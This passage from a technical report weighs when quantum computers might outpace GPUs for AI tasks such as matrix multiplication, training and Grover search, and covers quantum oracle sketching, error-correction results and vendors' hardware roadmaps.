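Gundlach and colleagues also used trends in the number, speed and error rates of superconducting qubits to project when each kind of quantum algorithm would overtake a GPU. They varied the growth rates one at a time and multiplied the running times by factors from a thousandth to 10,000. In almost every variation, quantum matrix multiplication overtakes a GPU only after 2050, if at all. Faster growth in the number of qubits made little difference, because a problem of size *N* needs only about log *N* logical qubits, so running time limits the problem size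 before the number of qubits does. Only faster gates made a significant difference for matrix multiplication.

Their estimated date for Grover's algorithm moves much later under assumptions that favour GPUs, but hardly any earlier under assumptions that favour the quantum computer. Testing these assumptions gives some protection against errors in the 10¹³ figure, but not against a new algorithm.

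### An optimistic calculator from the same group

Thompson, Gundlach and others have also published much earlier dates. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) predicts that quantum search will first have an economic advantage in 2030 on hardware from IBM or IonQ, and in 2025 on hardware from QuEra. These predictions use the companies' own plans for adding qubits, which Mejia and colleagues call overly optimistic, especially QuEra's. The date for QuEra has already passed.

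Each date is also the first year in which a quantum computer is faster for at least one problem size, however long the computation takes. For IBM, the calculator starts with a speed ratio of about 6,000 and an ordinary computer with 10⁸ processors, and adds a penalty because IBM's qubits interact only with their neighbours. The 2030 crossover is then a search through about 4 × 10²⁴ items that takes nearly five months. So a date of 2030 from this tool doesn't mean that the machine would be useful to a company by then.

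The calculator assumes that quantum computers gain 10% a year on ordinary ones in speed, and another 10% in cost. If GPU performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, quantum performance per dollar would have to improve by about 66% a year just to achieve the gain in cost. Users can change these settings, which strongly affect the results for search. They affect the results for Shor's factoring algorithm less, because its speedup is so large that a quantum computer overtakes an ordinary one almost as soon as it has enough qubits.

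### A complete training run

Individual operations such as matrix multiplication leave open whether a quantum computer could train a network in a completely different way. Wolf and colleagues, who mostly work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, tested the proposal in which training time grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. Junyu Liu and colleagues had put it forward in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2024). It uses a quantum solver for linear equations, such as HHL, as follows:

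1. An ordinary computer works out how each weight should change, and approximates this rule by a polynomial in the weights.
2. Each product of two or three weights becomes an unknown in its own right. An equation that contains *w*² isn't linear in *w*, but it becomes linear if *w*² counts as a separate unknown. Products of more than three weights are left out.
3. The equations for 100 training steps go into one large linear system. For *d* weights it has 101 × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³) unknowns, or about 10¹¹ for a network with only 1,000 weights.
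4. The quantum computer prepares a state that encodes the solution.
5. Repeated runs and measurements reveal the weights after the last step.

Wolf and colleagues compared this with ordinary computing at three levels, each including more of the work than the last. In their main example, the result has only 100 non-zero weights, however large the network is.

| Work included | Ordinary method | Crossover size | Time at the crossover |
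|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | a standard solver for the same equations | about 10³ parameters | about 10⁹ seconds |
| Solver, loading and readout | the same solver | about 10⁶ parameters | about 10¹⁹ seconds |
| Whole training pipeline | stochastic gradient descent | about 10²¹ parameters | about 10²⁰ seconds |

Taken alone, the quantum solver overtakes the ordinary one early because its work grows only with the logarithm of *d*, while the ordinary solver's work grows with *d*³. Even so, 10⁹ seconds is more than 30 years, and a laptop could train the same network in minutes by the usual method.

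Readout causes the first shift, because the quantum computer has to solve the equations again for every measurement. It needs about *r*³/ε² repetitions, where *r* is the number of non-zero weights and ε is the allowed error. For 100 weights and an error of 1%, that is 10¹⁰. The crossover size increases by only the cube root of this number, a factor of about 2,000, because the ordinary solver slows down so quickly as the network grows. Loading adds little in this estimate only because Wolf and colleagues count each request for data as a single gate.

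The second shift comes from comparing the quantum method with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. This comparison is fairer because nobody trains a network by solving equations with *d*³ unknowns. Gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to *d*. For a million parameters, 100 steps would take about two days on the slow processor in the study, compared with more than 10¹⁹ seconds for the quantum method. The network has to be about 10¹⁵ times larger before the two methods are equally slow, and both then take around 10²⁰ seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

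Beyond the crossover, the quantum method could be at most about 100 times faster. An ordinary computer must still calculate the slope of the error once every 100 training steps, which takes about a hundredth of the work of gradient descent. Covering more steps at once would raise this limit, but it would also move the crossover further away, because the quantum solver's work grows with the square of the number of steps.

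The assumption of 100 non-zero weights is also extremely generous to the quantum computer. If a tenth of the weights are non-zero, the quantum computer never overtakes the GPU once readout is included. For the full pipeline to overtake it, the number of non-zero weights must grow more slowly than the fifth root of *d*, which is about 160 for a model with 100 billion weights. Gradient descent returns every weight, so the two methods don't produce the same result.

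### Testing the assumptions in both directions

Wolf and colleagues assume an ordinary processor that does only 10⁹ operations a second. Replacing it with a GPU that does 10¹⁵ would move the last crossover from about 10²¹ to 10²⁷ parameters. They also assume a quantum computer that does a logical gate in 10 nanoseconds, about 10,000 times faster than the speeds Gundlach and colleagues assume. Using the slower speeds as well would move the crossover to about 10³¹ parameters.

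Wolf and colleagues leave out several other things the quantum computer must do, such as preparing the special states that difficult gates use up and repeating failed runs. They also assume that training is stable in a strict mathematical sense, which requires the error to curve upwards in every direction, and this is rarely true of ordinary networks.

Some of their choices put the quantum computer at a disadvantage. They use an older solver because it is the only one with a detailed published estimate that includes error correction. Its running time grows as κ²/ε², where κ is the condition number, while newer solvers need about κ × log(1/ε) steps. At their values of κ = 202 and ε = 1%, a newer solver might need about 400,000 times fewer steps if its constant factors are similar. Readout could also improve, and if it needed only about *r*/ε² repetitions, close to the theoretical minimum,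 that would save another factor of 10,000.

With both improvements and the fast 10-nanosecond gate, the crossover against a single GPU would fall from 10²⁷ to roughly 10¹⁷ parameters. That is still about a million times larger than a model with 100 billion parameters, and the run would take around a thousand years. The repetitions of the original method are independent, so running them in parallel would also help. But even with 10¹⁰ quantum computers, each would need almost 600 years for its one run at the crossover size.

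The weakest assumption behind the 10¹³ slowdown is the price of quantum computers. IBM charged $1.60 a second for access to a prototype, and mass production could make such machines much cheaper. If the price fell 1,000-fold and the machines ran at the same speed, the slowdown would be 10¹⁰. The crossover for Grover's algorithm would drop to 10²⁰ items, and a search of that size would take about 28 hours. If GPUs also improved 54-fold by 2036, the crossover would be larger, and a search of that size would take about two months. A quadratic speedup could therefore become useful for some enormous searches, but no known AI search is that large and meets Grover's conditions.

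However, the estimate implicitly includes a large price cut. It treats the prototype's 27 physical qubits as logical qubits, though they are too few to make even one good logical qubit. Searching 10²⁶ items takes 87 logical qubits just to number the items, or about 350,000 physical qubits at 4,000 each. For such a machine to cost $1.60 a second, the price per physical qubit would have to fall about 13,000-fold.

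Other kinds of hardware don't clearly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues found that trapped-ion computers have fewer errors than superconducting ones, but are about 1,000 times slower and 1,000 times more expensive. Neutral-atom computers cost about a tenth as much as superconducting ones and are about ten times slower. For Grover's algorithm, the lower price doesn't make up for the lower speed, because the crossover time is proportional to the price but inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A machine with a tenth of the price and a tenth of the speed would take ten times as long to reach the crossover.

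### What would overturn the result

Even if GPUs stopped improving today and the number of quantum operations per dollar doubled every year, a slowdown of 10¹³ would take 43 years to eliminate. At the width of today's large models, matrix multiplication would break even after 29 years, when the slowdown had fallen to about 16,000. With the penalty for 8-bit precision, the slowdown would have to fall to about 64, which would take 37 years. Searches would benefit more from much faster logical gates than from cheaper machines. If gates were 100 times faster at the same price, Grover's algorithm would break even after running for less than three hours.

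For training, the most important change would be an algorithm that gives more than a quadratic speedup on the main work, with little data to load and a short answer to read. Wolf and colleagues suggest that if a compact formula described how the weights change, the quantum computer could generate the equations as needed, without an ordinary computer first calculating the slope for every weight. This might be possible for systems with simple local rules, but nobody knows how to do it for ordinary neural networks.

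The slowdown hardly matters for algorithms with an exponential speedup. If an ordinary method takes *N* steps to process *N* numbers and a quantum one takes log₂ *N*, a slowdown of 10¹³ puts the crossover at about 5 × 10¹⁴ numbers. The quantum calculation would need about 50 logical qubits and take half a millisecond. But loading that many numbers one at a time, at 10⁵ a second, would take about 150 years. The forecast for these algorithms therefore depends on whether a quantum computer can use a large dataset without first storing it in a quantum memory.

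## Whether small quantum computers could learn from very large datasets

Most quantum algorithms for ordinary data need QRAM, and nobody knows how to build it cheaply. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) introduces quantum oracle sketching, a method that doesn't need QRAM. It lets a quantum computer learn from a stream of data while storing almost none of it. This is the strongest argument so far for quantum machine learning on ordinary data. The team works mainly at Caltech, Google and the quantum company Oratomic, and includes Neven.

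### How quantum oracle sketching works

Quantum algorithms look up data through queries. In the simplest kind, every address in a table holds 0 or 1, and a query flips the sign of the amplitude of each address that holds 1. Grover's algorithm does this in its second step. An amplitude can also turn part of the way, like the hand of a clock, and half a turn flips its sign. Quantum oracle sketching builds the half turn out of many small ones. With 1,000 addresses and 100,000 random samples from the table, it works like this:

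1. The qubits hold a superposition of all 1,000 addresses.
2. A sample arrives, which consists of one address and its value. If the value is 1, a gate turns the amplitude of that address by 1.8 degrees. If it is 0, nothing happens.
3. The computer discards the sample and takes the next one.
4. After 100,000 samples, each address has come up about 100 times. The amplitudes of addresses that hold 1 have turned by about 180 degrees, and the others have not moved.

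Because the samples are random, this query is slightly wrong. An address that should come up 100 times typically comes up about 10 times more or fewer, so its amplitude is rotated about 18 degrees too far or too little. Zhao and colleagues proved that the error grows only as *N*/*M*, where *N* is the number of addresses and *M* the number of samples. Overshoots and undershoots largely cancel on average, and errors at different addresses don't add up because each rotation affects only one address. For random rotations in general, the error can be as large as *N*²/*M*, in which case a single query would take about *N*² samples and any advantage would be lost.

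An algorithm that makes *Q* queries has to make each one *Q* times more accurate, so each needs *Q* times as many samples. The total is therefore proportional to:

samples = *N* × *Q*² / ε

Here ε is the allowed error of the whole calculation. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of turning random samples into queries can avoid the square. They also extended their own method from tables of 0s and 1s to lists of numbers, sparse matrices and noisy data.

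The algorithm ends with a quantum state that encodes the solution, such as the weights of a classifier. To extract a usable model, the computer makes a classical shadow. It prepares the state many times, measures each copy in a randomly chosen way and stores the results as ordinary bits. An ordinary computer can later use these bits to estimate many properties of the state. Zhao and colleagues' version also keeps track of signs, because a classifier uses the sign of a weighted sum to label a film review positive or negative. The result is a small ordinary model that can label any number of new items, as long as each has few non-zero features.

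### A proven saving in memory

Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer needs exponentially less memory than a classical computer for three tasks. The first is estimating one property of the solution to a set of linear equations, such as the heat that part of a power grid gives off. The second is sorting items into two classes with a flat boundary. The third is dimension reduction, which means finding the direction along which the items vary most.

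| Task | Size of the data | Quantum memory | Ordinary memory that is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | *N* unknowns | a power of log *N* | *N*^0.99 |
| Classification | *N* items with *D* features each | a power of log *D* | *D*^0.99 |
| Dimension reduction | *N* items with *D* features each | a power of log *D* | *D*^0.99 |

In each case the quantum computer needs roughly *N* samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result also holds if 0.99 is replaced by any other number below 1. The data must be sparse and meet other conditions similar to HHL's. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, so a machine with too little memory fails even with unlimited time to process the same samples. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, such a machine needs a number of samples that grows faster than any power of *N*.

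The proof starts from a problem in which each useful piece of information is scattered over blocks of *N* samples. An ordinary machine has to carry notes from one block to the next, and with *S* bits of memory it can carry at most *S* bits each time. Over *M* samples it crosses about *M*/*N* boundaries, so it carries at most *S* × *M*/*N* bits in total. If the problem takes an ordinary algorithm *C* queries, this total must be at least about *C*. The quantum computer uses about *NQ*² samples, and putting that in for *M* gives:

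*S* ≥ *C* / *Q*²

For Grover's search, *C* is about *N* and *Q* is about √*N*, so the formula gives no advantage. Zhao and colleagues instead used a problem called Forrelation, in which *Q* is a small constant and *C* is almost *N*. They showed that the three tasks in the table are general enough to contain it.

These hard cases are artificial, as they were for HHL. Zhao and colleagues respond that their algorithm works on every dataset that meets the conditions, and that any equally general ordinary method must also handle the hard cases. This is true, but a company that sorts film reviews doesn't need a method that general.

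The limit for classification also depends on the number of features, not the number of items. An ordinary program can learn a linear classifier from a stream by storing one weight per feature and adjusting the weights after each item. With 100 billion features, 16-bit weights would take up 200 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a few GPUs.

### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving on real data, using film reviews and measurements of gene activity in 68,000 individual blood cells. To match the quantum computer's performance, ordinary methods that store the whole dataset needed about a million times as much memory, and methods that process the data as a stream needed about 10,000 times as much. The team counted one logical qubit as equal to one stored number. The quantum computer needed fewer than 60 logical qubits.

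Nobody has run the full quantum algorithm on these data, even in simulation, because the circuits are too large to simulate. The team solved the problems with ordinary software and relied on their proof that a quantum computer would reach the same solution given enough samples. They simulated only the loading step, on smaller random examples, and the number of samples needed grew as the theory predicts.

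The number of qubits comes from a formula. If no row or column of the data has more than *s* non-zero entries, classifying one item takes:

qubits = 2 × log₂(*N* + 2*D*) + log₂(*s* + 1) + 3

With both logarithms rounded up, 100,000 reviews with 400,000 different words and *s* = 16,000 would need 40 + 14 + 3 = 57 qubits. A streaming program would store 400,000 weights, about 7,000 times the number of qubits. But at 16 bits each, those weights fill only 0.8 megabytes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 900 to 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, so 57 logical qubits would require roughly 50,000 to 230,000 physical ones.

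### The cost in time

Zhao and colleagues write that an ordinary computer with plenty of memory would have a similar running time to their quantum method for large problems, and might be faster in practice because its gates are faster.

In the phase example, with a table of a billion addresses, an algorithm that makes 100 queries and an allowed error of 10%, the quantum computer needs 10¹⁴ samples, leaving out constant factors. At 10⁵ samples a second, a generous rate because each sample takes several gates, this would take 32 years, and the qubits would have to hold their state throughout. An ordinary computer could store the whole table in 125 megabytes. About 2 × 10¹⁰ random samples would cover nearly every address, which would take a few minutes at 100 million samples a second.

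Speed matters less if the data arrive slowly or nobody can store them. Zhao and colleagues mention particle colliders and telescope surveys, where a small quantum computer might keep up with the incoming data, while researchers using an ordinary computer might have to repeat the experiment. Many of the rotations can happen in any order, so future machines might do some in parallel.

AI developers rarely have this problem. A training set of 10¹³ tokens takes up about 18 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks, and arithmetic accounts for most of the cost of training. Zhao and colleagues' tasks are also linear, unlike neural networks with several layers. Kerenidis accepts their proof but classes the method as traditional machine learning, not deep learning. Nobody has shown how to train a large neural network this way.

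### Follow-up work

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) is the first independent test of the method's practical requirements. Markidis used the method to match 32 artificial DNA sequences with their relatives. In an error-free simulation, 8,192 samples gave 99% accuracy, although the sequences contain 16,288 overlapping fragments. The answers therefore became reliable well before the query was exact. With *Q* queries and *M* samples, the error grew roughly as *Q*²/*M*, in line with the theory.

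The circuits were too deep for today's hardware. For a smaller version with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, Markidis needed a circuit about a million gates deep. Combining samples with the same address reduced this to between 420,000 and 960,000. Today's physical gates fail about once in a thousand operations, so the calculation would fail long before the end. The computer would also have to use incoming samples to control a calculation already in progress, but most quantum computers accept only complete programs. Markidis avoided this by preparing the circuits in advance, but then the proven memory advantage no longer applies.

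Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, point out that Zhao and colleagues' lower limit on the memory ordinary machines need assumes that samples arrive in blocks with a particular structure. Bouland and colleagues proved an exponential quantum memory advantage for data in a completely random order, but only for two problems about error-correcting codes and polynomials, neither of which is a machine-learning task.

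Voronova (2026), in *Four Ways to Stream*, found cases where a quantum memory doesn't help. For example, quantum and ordinary computers both need memory proportional to the size of a network to tell long cycles in it from cycles twice as long. She also proved that for one standard problem, answering *m* questions from a stored quantum state takes a number of qubits proportional to *m*, because measuring the state destroys it. Answering more questions with a small memory requires fresh data to keep arriving so that the state can be rebuilt.

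This limit is relevant to a suggestion by Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom, McClean, also worked on quantum oracle sketching. They imagine a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits next to a language model, which would record everything that ever passes through it. They acknowledge that it could answer only certain questions, and only a limited number of times. If those questions were like Voronova's, the limit would be a few hundred answers, give or take a constant factor, whereas a hard disk can be read repeatedly without such a limit. Tomašev and colleagues also say that the running time may remain a practical barrier.

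### Learning from quantum data

The loading problem disappears if the data are already quantum states, for example from a sensor whose qubits respond directly to a field or a particle. Suppose a device emits 50 qubits at a time, and a physicist wants to know whether it always emits the same unknown state or a completely random one each time. If she measures each batch as it arrives, she needs on the order of 2²⁵ batches, or about 30 million. If she can store one batch and compare it with the next in a swap test, she needs only ten pairs to be 99.9% sure, because identical states always pass the test and random ones pass half the time.

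In 2022 the physicist Hsin-Yuan Huang, later a co-author of the oracle-sketching paper, and colleagues at Google, Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere published an experiment of this kind in *Science*. According to Spiropulu and Neven, it showed that processing quantum states before measuring them can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed, even on today's noisy machines. No amount of ordinary computing can make up the difference, because measuring each state separately destroys the information. Tomašev and colleagues report that later work proved a strict advantage from processing only two copies of a state at a time.

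This result is stronger than most in quantum machine learning, but it has few uses so far. The largest advantages need many qubits, while most quantum sensors in use today rely on single particles or collections of independent ones. Engineers would also have to transfer the states from the sensor to the computer without measuring them. Tomašev and colleagues say it is still unclear which present-day problems would benefit. The advantage does not apply to the text, images and video used to train today's large models, because these consist of ordinary bits.

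### Quantum simulation as a source of training data

A quantum computer could also help AI by calculating how molecules and materials behave. Chemists already train neural networks on such calculations, but ordinary computers have to approximate them, especially where the motions of many electrons depend strongly on one another. A network learns the errors in its training data along with everything else. With a quantum computer, the work would go as follows:

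1. Chemists choose a set of molecules that ordinary methods handle badly.
2. The quantum computer simulates each one and returns a few numbers, such as its energy.
3. A neural network on GPUs learns to predict these numbers from the structure of the molecule.
4. The network then makes predictions for millions of other molecules, without the quantum computer.

This plan avoids most of the obstacles to quantum machine learning, because a molecule has a short description, the simulation is long and the answer is small. The quantum computer's slowness also matters only in step 2, which runs once per training example. Theory supports the plan, since some quantum physics problems that seem too hard for an ordinary computer become easy for a simple model with the right training data. But researchers believe other problems, such as factoring, stay hard even with training data.

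Spiropulu and Neven give protein structure and fusion research as examples of fields where data are scarce. Scientists took about 50 years to assemble the main collection of protein structures, and their methods often fail when a protein is bound to a membrane or another molecule. A team from Google and Berkeley has shown that the behaviour of nuclear spins, which a quantum computer can help interpret, reveals the geometry of small organic molecules. Using this method on proteins remains a plan because they are much larger. In fusion research, designers need to know how fast particles slow down in extremely dense, hot matter. Experiments last less than a few billionths of a second, and Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

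Better training data would reduce the total cost of AI computing only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that models of chemistry and materials used 5% of the world's AI computing. If better data made that part free, the same budget would cover 1.05 times as much work.

### The argument for quantum AI

Simulation is one part of Spiropulu and Neven's broader argument. AI builds models of the world from data, the world obeys quantum physics, and ordinary computers generally need exponential time to solve the equations of quantum physics. They conclude that an AI system that can use a quantum computer will be able to do things that one without it cannot. They also cite factoring, which they say would take hours on a quantum computer and trillions of years on a supercomputer, and optimisation, where a better solution to a design or scheduling problem is valuable in itself. They count at least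 70 quantum algorithms that scale better than ordinary ones, and expect more.

The argument is weakest on optimisation. Spiropulu and Neven say that for many of these problems the number of steps falls quadratically, which is too little to overcome the quantum slowdown except on enormous problems. The exponential gains they mention apply to a few special problems. They also think a quantum AI could plausibly beat an ordinary one at chess or Go, but they don't estimate how long each move would take.

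The argument is much stronger for chemistry and physics, where an AI system would use a quantum computer as a tool. Spiropulu and Neven compare it to a programmable physics or chemistry lab. They also suggest that quantum AI might ease machine learning's growing demand for both data and computing power, but their examples support the claim about data far better than the claim about computing power. A company with such a machine might be able to train a materials model that nobody could train today, while its language models might still cost as much to train as its competitors' models.

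## When quantum hardware could be large and fast enough

Simulating molecules and learning from quantum data are the uses of quantum computers with the best theoretical support, and both need fault-tolerant machines much larger than today's. Ordinary AI work would need machines that are also fast and cheap. Several companies plan to build large fault-tolerant machines around 2029, and error correction improved a lot in 2026. A forecast depends on both what these machines will be able to do and whether the companies meet their dates.

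### Four numbers to track

News reports usually give the number of physical qubits, which is a poor guide to what a machine can calculate. In BetaKit's *Has quantum computing reached an inflection point?*, Sam Stanwyck, who directs quantum products at Nvidia, cites a simulation of about 65,000 qubits that sounded impressive until it became clear that the qubits barely interacted.

Four other numbers are more useful. The number of logical qubits limits the size of the problem, and the logical error rate limits the length of the program. If each operation fails with probability ε, a program of 1/(2ε) operations finishes without an error about 61% of the time, so an error rate of one in a million allows about 500,000 operations at that success rate. The number of logical operations per second determines how long the program takes, and the cost per operation determines whether a GPU would be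 cheaper. Company roadmaps usually give the number of logical qubits and the error rate, but rarely the speed or the cost.

Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, measured program length and speed on the same scale for several machines. They ran random programs of increasing size and recorded the largest that passed a quality threshold of 61%. They counted a one-qubit rotation as one operation and a two-qubit gate as two.

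| Machine | Physical qubits | Largest program, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM's ibm_boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios, using logical qubits | 98 | 40 | 4.9 |

Quantinuum's Helios has the fewest qubits and runs programs seven times as long as the other machines do, but Google's Willow is 66,000 times faster than Helios. The measured speeds include pauses between programs, which probably explain much of the difference in speed between Google's and IBM's chips, since both use superconducting circuits. Many of the researchers work for Quantinuum, though Google staff ran the tests on Willow.

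Proctor and colleagues also estimated how long a program two well-known problems would need. Breaking a common form of encryption (RSA with 2,048-bit keys) would take about 250 million operations. Calculating the energy of FeMoco, a cluster of metal atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into fertiliser, would take about 340 million. Both programs are more than 100,000 times longer than any that Helios can run.

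### The Helios memory test

In October 2026 Quantinuum reported about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking on Helios, which stores its qubits in electrically charged barium atoms. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 per million for Google's Willow chip in comparable tests. Google's first result for Willow, in 2024, was about 1,430 per million. The 772 figure probably comes from *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025), in which Google's team trained a program to adjust a chip's control signals.

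Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) report the Helios result in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*. They stored one logical qubit in codes of three sizes. A code's distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored value without any check detecting them. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors.

| Code distance | Physical qubits used | Errors it can always correct | Logical errors per million rounds |
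|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 2 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 3 | 5 |

Each step up in distance means one more physical error has to happen before the code fails. If the physical error rate is a twelfth of the error-correction threshold, each step makes logical errors about 12 times rarer. Lavasani and colleagues got the factor of 12 by fitting a line through all three results. The measured reductions were about 14-fold and then 8-fold.

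The last result is uncertain because it rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 failures per million rounds. The factor of 12 also depends on the decoder, the program that works out which errors occurred. The factor was 7 or 8 with two neural networks fast enough to keep up with the machine, and 12 with a slower program. All decoding took place after the experiment.

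The size of this factor determines how many physical qubits a large machine needs. To reach one logical error in 100 million rounds, Helios would need distance 13, or 253 physical qubits per logical qubit, if its errors kept falling 12-fold per step. Willow's errors fell about 2.1-fold per step in the 2024 tests. At that rate, starting from 772 per million, Willow would need distance 37, or about 2,700 physical qubits per logical qubit. Halving its physical error rate would reduce that to about 720. Quantinuum told Live Science that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits in its design and 900,000 in a competing superconducting one, but that comparison could change quickly if superconducting chips improve.

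These projections assume that increasing the code distance cuts errors by the same factor in long programs as in short ones. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that this did not hold on one of IBM's chips, where going from distance 3 to 6 cut errors 2.4-fold in the first 13 rounds but only 1.2-fold between rounds 61 and 101. Errors that persisted from round to round built up, possibly because qubits had slipped out of the two states used for calculation. Lavasani and colleagues found no sign of such a build-up on Helios, where laser pulses return most such qubits to those states, but their runs lasted only 20 rounds.

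Comparing errors per round also leaves out speed. A round takes about a microsecond on Google's Willow and at least several milliseconds on Quantinuum's Helios. Helios would run for at least ten minutes before an error, and Willow for about a millisecond. But in ten minutes Willow could complete more than 500 million rounds, and Helios about 200,000. Google mainly needs larger codes to reduce errors, while Quantinuum also needs a faster machine.

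### Why calculating is harder than storing

A machine can store a logical qubit by repeating the same error checks, but to calculate it must also apply gates between logical qubits, which can spread errors from one to another. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for both tasks on Helios, using the same error-correcting code. There were about 46 errors per million rounds for each stored qubit and about 280 per million operations on two logical qubits, about six times as many.

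Those operations came from a limited set called Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any program that uses only Clifford gates, so a useful quantum program also needs other gates, such as the T gate. In most designs, each T gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state". The decoder also has to keep up with the calculation, because the next step can depend on its result. Lavasani and colleagues list preparing magic states and decoding fast enough as work still to do.

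Proctor and colleagues ran complete programs with T gates on up to eight logical qubits. The largest successful one had 40 operations, while the same machine managed 1,504 without error correction. Error correction therefore reduced the size of the programs the machine could run in this test, although the team had chosen a simple code and better ones exist. They expect a machine with 20 to 30 logical qubits, made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, to run more than 10,000 operations. A machine without error correction would probably not go far beyond that number, so reaching it with logical qubits would be a good milestone.

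Quantinuum (2026) describes the memory result as "five errors per million operations", which could be mistaken for an error rate in calculations. It also says that this code needs up to 37 physical qubits per logical qubit. That figure excludes the 36 qubits that carry out the checks. When they are included, the code uses most of the machine's qubits.

### Superconducting circuits, ions, atoms and photons

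The table gives approximate figures for the four main kinds of hardware. The error rates are for gates between two physical qubits.

| Qubit | Companies | Speed | Error rate | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuit | IBM, Google | gates take under 0.1 microseconds, a round of checks about 1 | 0.1% to 0.3% | chips need a lot of wiring and cooling, and most qubits connect only to neighbours |
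| Trapped ion | Quantinuum, IonQ | milliseconds, including moving and cooling the ions | under 0.1% | any two qubits can interact, but machines have only about 100 |
| Neutral atom | QuEra | gates take under 1 microsecond, moving and measuring atoms up to milliseconds | 0.3% to 0.5% | laboratories have trapped thousands of atoms |
| Photon | PsiQuantum | potentially very fast | about 1%, plus lost photons | chip factories can make the parts, but many gates fail and need repeating |

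Ions make few errors partly because every ion of an element is identical and well isolated from its surroundings. But Quantinuum's machine has to move two ions together and cool them before they can interact. Neutral atoms are also identical and also have to be moved, though lasers can move many at once. Superconducting circuits stay in place and respond to microwave pulses within nanoseconds, but no two are exactly alike, and they pick up more disturbance from the chip around them.

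Slow gates matter less in chemistry than in AI. Proctor and colleagues estimate that a machine would need to run about 800 operations per second to finish the FeMoco calculation in five days. That is less than three times the speed of Helios without error correction. For AI work, the machine would have to overtake a GPU, and with Grover's algorithm, this would take a million times longer if its gates were 1,000 times slower at the same price. Low error rates reduce the number of physical qubits needed, but this makes up for only part of the difference in speed.

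### Plans for 2029 and after

IBM has the most specific plan. According to the newsletter writer radiofarside, in *Q Bits, 4 Bits, 6 Bits, a Dollar*, IBM intends to finish Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits and the ability to run programs of 100 million gates. Its successor, Blue Jay, would have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion gates in 2033 or later. IBM plans to use qLDPC codes, a newer family of error-correcting codes in which each check can involve qubits that are far apart. One of IBM's codes stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, or 24 per logical qubit. qLDPC codes need long connections across the chip and more complicated decoding, and no one has yet shown them working in a large machine.

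Quantinuum plans to have Apollo, its fault-tolerant machine, available by 2029. Its 2024 roadmap called for Apollo to have hundreds of logical qubits with error rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. The company now says Helios has reached Apollo's target range for accuracy, but only the end with the higher error rates. An error rate of 10⁻⁵ allows about 50,000 operations, and 10⁻¹⁰ allows about five billion.

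Google's roadmap ends with a machine of a million physical qubits and a logical error rate of about 10⁻¹³. It gives no date, though in 2021 the company was aiming for 2029. In its 2024 roadmap, QuEra promised 100 logical qubits in 2026. PsiQuantum said in 2024 that a machine with about a million physical qubits would be running in Brisbane by the end of 2027. Neither QuEra nor PsiQuantum gave a gate count comparable to IBM's.

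The table's last column shows how long an H100, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take to perform as many operations as each machine's longest program contains.

| Machine | Logical qubits | Longest program | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Starling (2029) | 200 | 100 million | 0.1 microseconds |
| IBM Blue Jay (2033 or later) | 2,000 | 1 billion | 1 microsecond |
| Quantinuum Apollo (2029) | hundreds | 50,000 to 5 billion, from its error target | at most 5 microseconds |
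| Google's final milestone (undated) | about 1,000 | 5 trillion, from its error target | 5 milliseconds |

In one second, the GPU does ten million times as many operations as Starling's longest program contains, so Starling could not do any meaningful share of a neural network's arithmetic. GPUs still could not replace Starling, because they generally cannot simulate 200 logical qubits. At 10,000 gates per second, roughly the speed that Gundlach and colleagues assume, Starling would need almost three hours to run its longest program, which has 100 million gates. At the 4.9 operations per second that Helios reached with logical qubits, the same program would take about eight months.

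The companies have not published a cost per logical operation, so this estimate is rough. A machine that cost $100 million, lasted five years and ran continuously at 10,000 operations per second would do about 1.6 trillion operations, or 16,000 per dollar. A GPU does about 10¹⁸ per dollar, so the quantum slowdown would be about 6 × 10¹³, roughly six times the 10¹³ estimated earlier from IBM's prices. A machine ten times cheaper and ten times faster would reduce it to 6 × 10¹¹.

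### How earlier targets turned out

Companies have often met targets for hardware they could count, and have done worse when the target was a useful machine.

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google, 2017: beat a supercomputer at one task by the end of the year | achieved in 2019, two years late |
| Rigetti, 2018: 128 qubits within 12 months | missed; its largest machine had 80 in early 2022 |
| IBM, 2020: 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023 | all met |
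| Honeywell (now part of Quantinuum), 2020: raise "quantum volume" tenfold every year for five years | met in 2025 |
| IBM, 2022: 4,158 qubits in 2025 | dropped in favour of smaller, more accurate chips |
| PsiQuantum: a million qubits by about 2025 | missed; moved to 2027 |
| QuEra, 2024: 100 logical qubits in 2026 | no public sign of it by November 2026 |

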